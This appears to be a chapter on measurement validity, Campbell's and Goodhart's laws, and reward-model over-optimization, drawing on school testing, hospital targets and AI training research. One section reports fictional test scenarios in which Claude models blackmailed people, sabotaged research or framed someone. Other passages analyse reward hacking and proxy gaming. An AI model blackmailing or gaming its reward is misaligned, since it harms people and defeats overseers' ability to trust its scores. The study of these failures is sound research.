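Evaluators can correct some judging errors by having experts check a random sample of answers. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, explain that such samples allow valid estimates even when an AI model's labels are badly biased. Suppose an automated judge passes 80 percent of all answers, but its pass rate on the sample is ten points higher than the experts'. The corrected estimate is then about 70 percent. This method does not correct errors in the experts' own judgement.

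### Coaching a model for an alignment test

Gulliksen's example of the coached pupils has a counterpart in alignment training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional situations in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations similar to the test in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for its behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training,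 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

Training worked better with examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice based on Anthropic's constitution. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of these examples improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test. They also gave the best overall result in the broader audit, which corresponds to pupils' schoolwork improving along with their test scores in the coaching experiment. A low blackmail rate was therefore better evidence of good behaviour in the model trained to give advice than in the one trained on cases like the test.

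Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The results support this, but the advice examples also differed from the others in format and subject. The quality of the answers also mattered. Without a final step where Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. Anthropic designed both the training and the audits, which cover a limited range of situations, so the audits might miss failures that other evaluators would look for.

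### Do human constructs apply to machines?

AI evaluations describe AI systems with words for human qualities, such as "honest" or "reasoning". This is less of a problem for reward models that score helpfulness, because helpfulness is a relation between an answer and the person using it, and researchers can check whether that person succeeded. Claims about a quality of the AI system itself are harder to justify.

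Tests designed for people rely on facts about people that may not hold for language models. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's success on these problems would not show how it handles larger numbers. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, but small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer.

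Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many of the attributes people want to measure in AI overlap or lack clear definitions. AI systems also change with further training, and their behaviour can vary greatly with context. In a related test from the blackmail experiments, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If changing the name can alter the result this much, it is unclear whether the test measures a stable trait of the model or how it plays a particular character.

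Human constructs may be useful for testing language models because the models learn from human writing and may have picked up human patterns of behaviour from it. Kutasov and colleagues tried to make use of this by writing about 12,000 stories in which an AI showed psychological skills such as setting healthy boundaries and managing self-criticism. Few of the stories involved blackmail, but adding them to other training reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This would be surprising if human traits had no counterpart in the model, though the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

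Experimental models that remembered the constitution better also gave answers closer to it and did better on the blackmail test. This is a small example of the network of relationships that Cronbach and Meehl wanted, measured in models rather than people. But the models had received different amounts of training on the constitution, and more training could have improved all three results even if no single trait underlies them.

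Perrier thinks that psychological measurement suits some AI behaviour, such as apparent scheming, better than the methods physicists use for hardware. Its methods do not require a human subject, but researchers cannot assume that two abilities that are correlated in people are also correlated in a model. They have to measure the relationship in models and check it again after any training that might have changed it.

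## Campbell's law and indicators that carry rewards

A validity study shows how well a measure works under the conditions of the study, and those conditions can change once money or jobs depend on the result. Campbell had helped to invent the multitrait-multimethod table in 1959, and by the 1970s he was studying how governments evaluate social programmes. In his 1976 paper, Campbell stated what he called two "pessimistic laws":

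- The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.
- The more they use it, the more it will tend to distort the process that it should be monitoring.

Campbell's first law is about the number, and his second is about the work it measures. People usually combine the two as "Campbell's law", but a number can be accurate while the work suffers. Campbell proposed the laws cautiously, "at least for the U.S. scene", and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

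### Votes, burglaries and nails

Campbell's first example compares Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote counts, while the census had few, and a dishonest official could easily have evaded them. Yet people distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so many people had tried to corrupt the counts. Politicians had made little use of the census, and for decades officials had neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each one. The example suggests that strong incentives can defeat strong safeguards, but Campbell relied on the reputations of the two counts because he had no measurements of their errors. The census also had faults unrelated to corruption, such as missing many young black men.

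Police departments illustrate both laws. Some places judged them by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they solved. Suppose residents report 100 burglaries and the police solve 20, or 20 percent. If officers never record 20 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises to 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. If they instead persuade a burglar they have caught to confess to 15 of the unsolved burglaries, it rises to 35 percent. Campbell reports that Jerome Skolnick, who studied police work in the 1960s, found both practices. The first was hard to detect because nobody else recorded the complaints. The second did more harm, because a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more crimes, and Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false.

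Soviet output targets distorted production even when factories reported their figures accurately. The value, weight and number of a factory's products were each a useful summary of its output until planners made them targets. A nail factory made its largest nails when the target was weight and its smallest when the target was the number of items. When the target was value, factories kept making a single product to avoid stopping to retool. As a result, the country had too many of some goods and too few of others. Managers also had a reason to limit output, because planners based the next target on the previous year's output. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of English health targets, quote an earlier description of the result: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

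A more verifiable indicator may not solve the problem. Early in the Vietnam War, official estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, so the American military began to count only the bodies left on the battlefield. It then rated its units by this count, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell blames this pressure for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, but his account is too short to show how much the indicator contributed.

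### Goodhart and Lucas made different claims

Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique all date from the mid-1970s, and all describe a relationship that changes when somebody acts on it. Writers often treat them as one idea, but Goodhart and Lucas were writing about economic policy, and neither made Campbell's claim.

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed his law in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) explain in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks in several countries had looked for a monetary quantity with a stable relationship to inflation and tried to control inflation by targeting that quantity. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart stated the general rule that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for purposes of control.

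Suppose that bank deposits have risen and fallen with total spending, and a central bank decides to limit deposits. Borrowers may turn to lenders that the limit does not cover. The figure for deposits is still accurate, but it no longer predicts spending well. Goodhart's law concerns this loss of predictive value, which can occur even if nobody falsifies a figure and banks do their work as well as before.

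In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording covers exam results and hospital waits as easily as money, which helps explain why people now use Goodhart's name for the problem Campbell described. Bevan and Hood also bring the two laws closer together when they explain Goodhart's law by the way people change their conduct if they know somebody will use their data to control them.

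In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised economists' practice of predicting the effects of new policies with equations estimated from past data. He objected that such equations describe how people behaved under the old policies, and that people's behaviour depends partly on the policies they expect. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises, because employers mistake rising prices for stronger demand for their own goods. If a government then promises to keep inflation high, employers learn to expect it, and unemployment may not fall. Nobody in this example is rewarded based on the statistics, which may be sound.

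The distinction matters because the two problems need different solutions. Auditors can catch police officers who leave complaints off the books, but they can't help a central bank whose deposit figures are already correct. A reward model whose scores stop tracking quality during training is closer to Goodhart's central bank case than to the police case, because nobody has tampered with the scores.

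### How much of a gain is real?

Campbell's anecdotes show that indicators can go wrong, but not by how much. An audit measure makes an estimate possible, and one was available for the Texas state test in the 1990s. Pupils had to pass that test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to graduate, and the results affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

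Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tested samples of pupils across the country and carried no rewards for schools. To compare gains on the two tests, they expressed them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, which was only about a third of the gain on the state test and about the same as the NAEP gain in the rest of the country. The gap between white and black pupils shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap on NAEP was about twice as large as the gap on the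 state test.

The mathematics results were more encouraging. Fourth graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than pupils nationally, although their gains on the state test were larger. Texas's testing programme can't account for all of the NAEP gain, because it wasn't fully in operation until 1994. Eighth graders did only slightly better than the national trend.

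Klein and colleagues could not establish why results on the two tests differed. Narrow practice is a plausible explanation, because Texas published its questions after each test and used similar ones the following year. Teachers also reported spending a lot of time on preparation. But the state test followed the state's curriculum, and pupils may have learned some things that NAEP did not cover.

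A smaller study of about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools adds to the doubts. The pupils took the state tests in reading and mathematics and, a few weeks later, three other tests in mathematics and science. Schools that did well on one of the other tests usually did well on the rest, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. Their results on the state tests were almost unrelated to these, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. The corresponding correlations for individual pupils were 0.42 to 0.53, so state test scores were still useful for distinguishing strong pupils from weak ones. They seem to have been a poor basis for comparing schools, as one would expect if some schools coached much more than others. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from the 20 schools, which were not representative of Texas.

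Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had just praised Texas for its NAEP results. The two reports asked different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as seemingly contradictory. The other team compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and found that Texas did better than most. A state can have good schools even if scores on its own test are inflated.

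### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Unlike coaching pupils, altering their answer sheets is illegal. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how often teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated on the annual tests. They had every answer given by pupils in grades three to eight from 1993 to 2000, and looked for two signs of cheating. The first is that a class's scores jump one year and then stall or fall the next, as they should if the pupils have not learned the material. The second is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many weak pupils giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. In honest classrooms the two signs are only weakly related, so an excess of classrooms with both suggests cheating.

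Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred on at least one test in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms each year, depending on where they set the cutoffs. The true figure is probably higher, because when they tested the method by changing six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected fewer than 60 percent of cases.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check their predictions by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table gives average gains since the previous year, in the test's own units.

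| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated, reading | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers, reading | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random, reading and mathematics | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classrooms lost more than half their gain and fell below the citywide average of 14.3 for reading. The classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains, so rewarding test scores also rewarded some teachers who had taught well.

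Campbell's first law predicts more corruption when more depends on the indicator, and Chicago made more depend on test scores in 1996. It began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards it stopped promoting pupils in some grades who failed the tests. Under Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition, an average of 1.1 percent of classrooms counted as cheating on any given test. In classrooms with previous scores one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised this rate by roughly 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively. Classrooms one standard deviation above average faced little risk from either policy and showed no significant change.

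These are large increases for a fairly mild threat, since no elementary school on probation lost its staff during the period. Opportunity also mattered, as teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. The estimates still imply that the great majority of classrooms did not cheat in this way.

### Targets in English hospitals

The English health service provides evidence that targets can bring real improvements along with false figures. From 2001 the government published annual star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based heavily on a few key targets. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated organisations risked public embarrassment and dismissal.

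From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. When this became a key target for the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent by the end of the year. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

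Some of the reported improvement was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Altered records show a spike in responses at eight minutes and a gap just after it, instead of the uneven decline that accurate records show as the minutes pass. Services also differed widely in how many emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

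Other responses affected patients directly. Some hospitals made people wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that ambulance services later began sending several vehicles to the same call to be sure of meeting the eight-minute target, and stood down one in four vehicles before they arrived.

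Patient surveys suggest that the emergency departments did get faster, though not as fast as the official figures implied. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent two years later, when the official figure was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they stayed, but this could explain the rise only if their errors differed between the two years.

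Comparisons with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, support the same conclusion. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned admission to hospital, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. According to a London School of Economics (LSE) account of Bevan's research, waits grew in Wales while they fell in England, although funding and goals were broadly similar. Spot checks at 41 English hospital trusts found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three, which seems too few to explain a difference of this size.

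Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, or how much worse unmeasured care had become. In 2010 the economist Carol Propper and colleagues addressed both questions by comparing England with Scotland. They found that the targets had shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care or harming patients' health. Campbell's law is therefore better understood as a tendency whose strength depends on the stakes, the opportunities for cheating and the importance of what the indicator leaves out.

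### A teacher with two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a multitask model that explains why the same reward can help in one place and harm in another. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them.

Suppose that a teacher has ten hours a week to prepare lessons, and spends t hours on tested subjects and u hours on untested ones. Each extra hour on a subject helps less than the one before, so let the pupils' gains be √t and √u. If the school cares equally about both, then

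true value = √t + √u.

The best split is five hours each, which gives 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47. A teacher who shares the school's priorities will choose it without any bonus. Now the school pays for test results, and the bonus makes gains in tested subjects worth twice as much to the teacher, who therefore maximises

2√t + √u.

At the preferred split, the teacher gains nothing by moving a little time from one side to the other. This requires 2/√t = 1/√u, so t must be four times u. The teacher now spends eight hours on tested subjects and two on the rest. Test results rise 26 percent, from 2.24 to 2.83, while the true value falls 5 percent, from 4.47 to 4.24.

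The bonus did harm because this teacher was already working ten hours and could only move them around. Another teacher might prepare for four hours without a bonus, two for the tested subjects and two for the untested ones, for a true value of 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83. If the same bonus leads this teacher to work ten hours, with eight for the tested subjects, the untested subjects still get two hours and the true value rises by 50 percent to 4.24. Test results double, which overstates the improvement. English hospitals with very long waits may have been more like this second teacher.

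Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a weak bonus or a fixed salary can be better than a strong bonus when important work is hard to measure and competes for time with work that is easy to measure.

George Baker argued in 1992 that a performance measure can correlate well with a goal and still be a bad thing to reward, because the actions that raise the measure may not serve the goal. Suppose an hour of reading raises both a pupil's test score and reading ability by two points, while an hour of practice on old test questions raises the score by three points without improving ability. As long as teachers only have pupils read, scores track ability perfectly, and the test would do very well in a validity study. If pay then depends on scores, teachers have a reason to switch to old questions, and scores rise faster while ability stops improving. Altering an answer sheet is an extreme case, since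 it raises the score in very little time and teaches nothing.

Both models assume only that the worker has limited effort and responds to the reward, not that the worker is greedy or dishonest. Economists and AI researchers have therefore been able to apply them to trained systems. For example, mentioning goblins raised ChatGPT's reward, much as practising old questions raises test scores.

### When the reward leaves something out

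Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that reward functions are routinely incomplete too, for similar reasons, such as the limits on what engineers can successfully reward. People who sign an incomplete contract may expect a court to fill the gaps later with better information, but the gaps in a reward function stay unfilled during training unless the developers step in.

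Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much harm an incomplete proxy could do. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can keep raising the proxy by taking resources from the attributes the proxy leaves out.

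Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the levels of all four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these levels cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The figures below follow these rules, with an illustrative starting point and a minimum level of zero.

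| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this reversal using sensitivity, the true value that an attribute adds per unit of the limited resource it uses. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so exchanging some diversity for revenue raises the true value. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1. After that point, each further exchange lowers the true value.

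They prove that early gains like these occur when the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the robot does not waste resources. Under those conditions, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value. The second teacher's bonus instead worked by bringing in effort that nobody had been using.

Their main theorem concerns the later losses. A robot that fully optimizes an incomplete proxy will push true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the second condition limits the damage.

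How alarming the theorem is depends on whether its conditions fit a given system. Flattery can make a chatbot's advice worthless, but a single worthless answer can do only limited harm. A system that controls something people depend on, such as a water supply, could do much more. The theorem also assumes that the robot eventually gets as much of the proxy as the world allows, whereas developers usually stop training long before that and penalise large changes in the model.

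### A shortfall from the ideal

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI training more directly. A system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and its evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the true importance of a quality and r the reward for it. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the true goal. The system then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

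- covered by the evaluation: λr + (1 − λ)w
- not covered: (1 − λ)w.

Under their Proposition 1, the system puts no more effort into the uncovered qualities than an ideal system would, and the true value of its work is lower than the ideal. In the proof, the ratio of each quality's weight to its true importance is 1 − λ for uncovered qualities and always higher for covered ones, so a fixed budget of effort shifts towards what the evaluation covers. Because only one division of effort is ideal, any other is worse.

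The first teacher fits this model. With w = r = 1 and λ = ½, the weights are 1 and ½, the same two-to-one ratio as before. The split is therefore again eight and two, and the true value is 4.24 instead of 4.47.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their Proposition 1 supports a weaker conclusion, because it compares the optimized system only with the ideal, not with what the system would have done without optimization. Suppose that, before training, a model puts six of its ten units of effort into text that helps nobody and two into each quality, for a true value of 2.83. Training moves the six wasted units to the covered quality, and the true value rises to 4.24. Proposition 1 still holds, since the ideal is 4.47, but training has raised the true value by half and taken nothing from the uncovered quality. A system that falls short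 of the ideal is not necessarily reward hacking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do compare the outcome with a starting point, which is why they need stronger assumptions to prove that optimization does harm.

The proposition also depends on the reward ignoring some qualities altogether. Wang and Huang derive this from the fact that any evaluation is finite, and they treat a single overall score as covering only one dimension. But a single number can depend on many things. A teacher whose pay depended only on the school's true value, √t + √u, would choose the ideal split. For most AI tasks, nobody knows how to calculate such a number, so the practical worry remains, but it comes from the difficulty of measuring what matters, not from using a single score.

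Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", a quality's weight in the system's behaviour divided by its true importance. Developers could estimate it before release to predict what the system will overdo or neglect. The idea is useful, but developers would need to compare the indices of different qualities, because a fixed budget goes to whichever qualities have relatively high weights. Wang and Huang's rule that a covered quality will get too little effort if its index is below 1 is therefore wrong. Suppose the reward for tested subjects falls from 1 to 0.8. The weights become 0.9 and 0.5, so the index for tested subjects is 0.9, yet the teacher still gives them about 7.6 of the ten hours, well above the ideal five.

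Another of Wang and Huang's propositions concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool, and each pair of tools that can affect each other, adds a quality to evaluate, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Suppose every pair adds a quality and developers can run five checks per tool. With ten tools there are 55 qualities, and developers can check 50 of them. With 100 tools there are 5,050, and they can check 500, or about 10 percent. Wang and Huang infer that hacking becomes more severe "without bound", but many pairs of tools may hardly matter, so the share of qualities left unchecked doesn't measure the share of value lost.

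They suggest an experiment in which researchers give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities its evaluation ignores. If those qualities decline as the tools multiply, the mechanism is probably at work. The researchers would also have to measure the same qualities before training to find out whether optimization had made the model worse, or only less good than it could have been.

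## Why stronger optimization widens the gap between proxy and goal

Optimizing a proxy can make a system worse or only leave it short of the ideal, depending partly on how much optimization is applied. If a developer uses a reward model to choose the better of two answers, the choice will usually be better than a random one. Choosing the highest-scoring of a million answers is riskier, because a search that large is likely to find answers whose high scores come from flaws in the reward model.

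### Measuring optimization strength

Researchers call this kind of search best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer. The number n is a natural measure of optimization strength.

Training has no such number, because it changes the model itself. Researchers instead measure how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

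KL = average of log(new probability / old probability),

where the average is over the answers that the trained model writes. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. A model that has stopped writing 90 percent of its old answers, and writes each of the others ten times as often, has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3.

Best-of-n sampling also makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so it has a divergence too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

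### Picking the highest score

Suppose each answer's proxy score is its true value plus an error. Suppose also that value and error are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer picked at random then has a true value of 0 on average.

| Candidates | Expected score of the best | Expected value of the best | Shortfall |
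|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The expected value is always half the score, because value and error vary equally and a high score therefore owes as much to luck as to quality. More generally, when both average zero,

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If the error had only a quarter of the variance of the value, the share would be 80 percent.

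The scores are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. If someone picks an answer without looking at the scores, its score will be neither too high nor too low on average. But picking the highest score favours answers whose errors raised their scores, so the chosen answer will on average be worse than its score suggests. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes this point, known as the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler (2006).

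The shortfall more than doubles between 10 candidates and 1,000, but so does the value, so the larger search is still worthwhile. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the scores by halving them. This gives a realistic expectation without changing the choice, since the scores stay in the same order.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the score equals the true value for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining answer triggers a bug that adds a random amount between 100 and 10,000 points, regardless of the answer's true value.

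| Candidates | Value of the best, normal error | Value of the best, rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The proxy with the bug gives better results with up to 100 candidates. Among 10,000, however, several almost certainly trigger the bug, and the one with the largest bonus wins, even though it is no better than a random answer. Testing the proxy beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a check of 200 answers would find no errors 82 percent of the time.

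El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more general results of this kind. The outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. When error is independent of value, they find that:

- With normal error and normal value, stricter selection keeps raising the value.
- With exponential error and a value between 0 and 1, the value rises and then levels off. However high the cutoff, the errors that carry an answer past it exceed what was needed by the same average amount. Beyond a certain score, a higher one is therefore no further evidence of quality.
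- With power-law error, where very large errors are much more common, the value rises and then falls back to that of a random answer. Larger errors now overshoot the cutoff by more. Poor answers need larger errors to reach it, so among the top scorers the poor answers tend to score highest.

Heavy tails in the value can have the opposite effect. If a few answers are far better than all the others, and errors are less extreme, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

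El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that a high correlation between proxy and goal may give little protection. For errors with heavy tails, they suggest that selection can become counterproductive when the selected fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14 percent could then be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This threshold is not a general rule. In one of their examples, where both value and error had heavy tails, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

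Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard in training, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, there are policies (rules for choosing what to do or write) that combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A model could write an answer scoring more than 1,000 once in every 100 answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 15 points, at a divergence of 0.15. If it instead wrote an answer scoring more than a million once in every 100,000, the average would rise by the same 15 points, but the divergence would be only 0.0003. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so their average usefulness would hardly change, which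 makes "catastrophic" a strong word for this result.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it usually does. They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. If a chatbot used the best result in 1 percent of its answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points at a divergence of 13.

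They prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are also independent of value, relaxing the KL penalty raises the value of the best policy without limit. This assumes that value has no upper limit, which is doubtful for many tasks, since an answer to a factual question can only be so good. The assumption that errors are independent of value is even more doubtful.

### Errors that depend on value

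If some kinds of bad answer are harder to judge than good ones, stronger optimization can lower value even without heavy tails. Suppose that 90 percent of answers are honest. Their values follow a standard normal distribution, and their scores match their values exactly. The other 10 percent are bluffs. Each bluff has a value of −2, and its score is −2 plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 3, so the score is right on average but sometimes much too high.

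| Answers selected | Share that are bluffs | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | −0.20 |
| Score above 0 | 5% | 0.65 |
| Score above 1 | 10% | 1.17 |
| Score above 2 | 31% | 1.03 |
| Score above 3 | 80% | −0.93 |
| Score above 4 | 99% | −1.92 |

Moderate selection removes most of the worst answers, but strict selection keeps almost only the worst answers, because honest answers rarely score above 3. Yet over all answers, this proxy correlates better with value (0.76) than the proxy in the first example (0.71), which never did any harm.

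Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only middling answers, with values between −1 and 1, have errors in their scores. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers. As the cutoff rises, the expected value of the selected answers approaches 1, because the better middling answers need smaller errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues state that it approaches 0, but they are still right that strict selection misses much better answers.

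El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are heavier for worse outcomes. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

Not every dependence is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let value and error be correlated but jointly normal. If value varies more than error, the expected value above a cutoff m is approximately

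m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of value, b the variance of error and c their covariance. This keeps rising with m, although the proxy becomes less and less useful for ranking the selected answers. They call this outcome "benign". The sum a + c is the covariance between proxy and value, so in the jointly normal case a proxy that starts out positively correlated with value never becomes harmful. The bluffs escape this result because they are a separate group of answers with errors of their own.

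In another of their examples, large errors occur mainly where value is low, and stricter selection drives value to its minimum. Value falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the cutoff reduces value to a quarter of what it was when the tail parameter is 3, and to a sixteenth when the parameter is 5, which gives a lighter tail. A light tail is therefore not always safer when error depends on value.

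A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such a dependence could arise in a recommendation system. Users' tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 random settings of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting that was best for users. The model is very simple, but it shows that a large search can select a setting that is bad for users even when the proxy seems good on average.

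### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures that people call Goodhart's law into four variants. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The normal example is regressional. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone, so selection favours errors as well as quality. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, since Bayesian reasoning shows how much to discount a high proxy score. The bluffs are an extremal case, in which strong selection reaches a range where the proxy and the goal are related differently. This is harder to anticipate, because moderate selection gives little warning. The rare bug has features of both, since its error is independent of value, as in the regressional case, but its effect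 appears suddenly, as in the extremal one.

Both variants can occur when a search only chooses among existing answers. The causal variant involves changing something. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as a case in which the proxy and goal have no causal link, so raising one may not affect the other. For example, padding an answer does not make it better, even if longer answers are better on average. In the adversarial variant, somebody games the proxy on purpose, as the contractors did in Texarkana. Training can combine several variants because it produces new kinds of answers as well as selecting among old ones.

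### Over-optimization in language models

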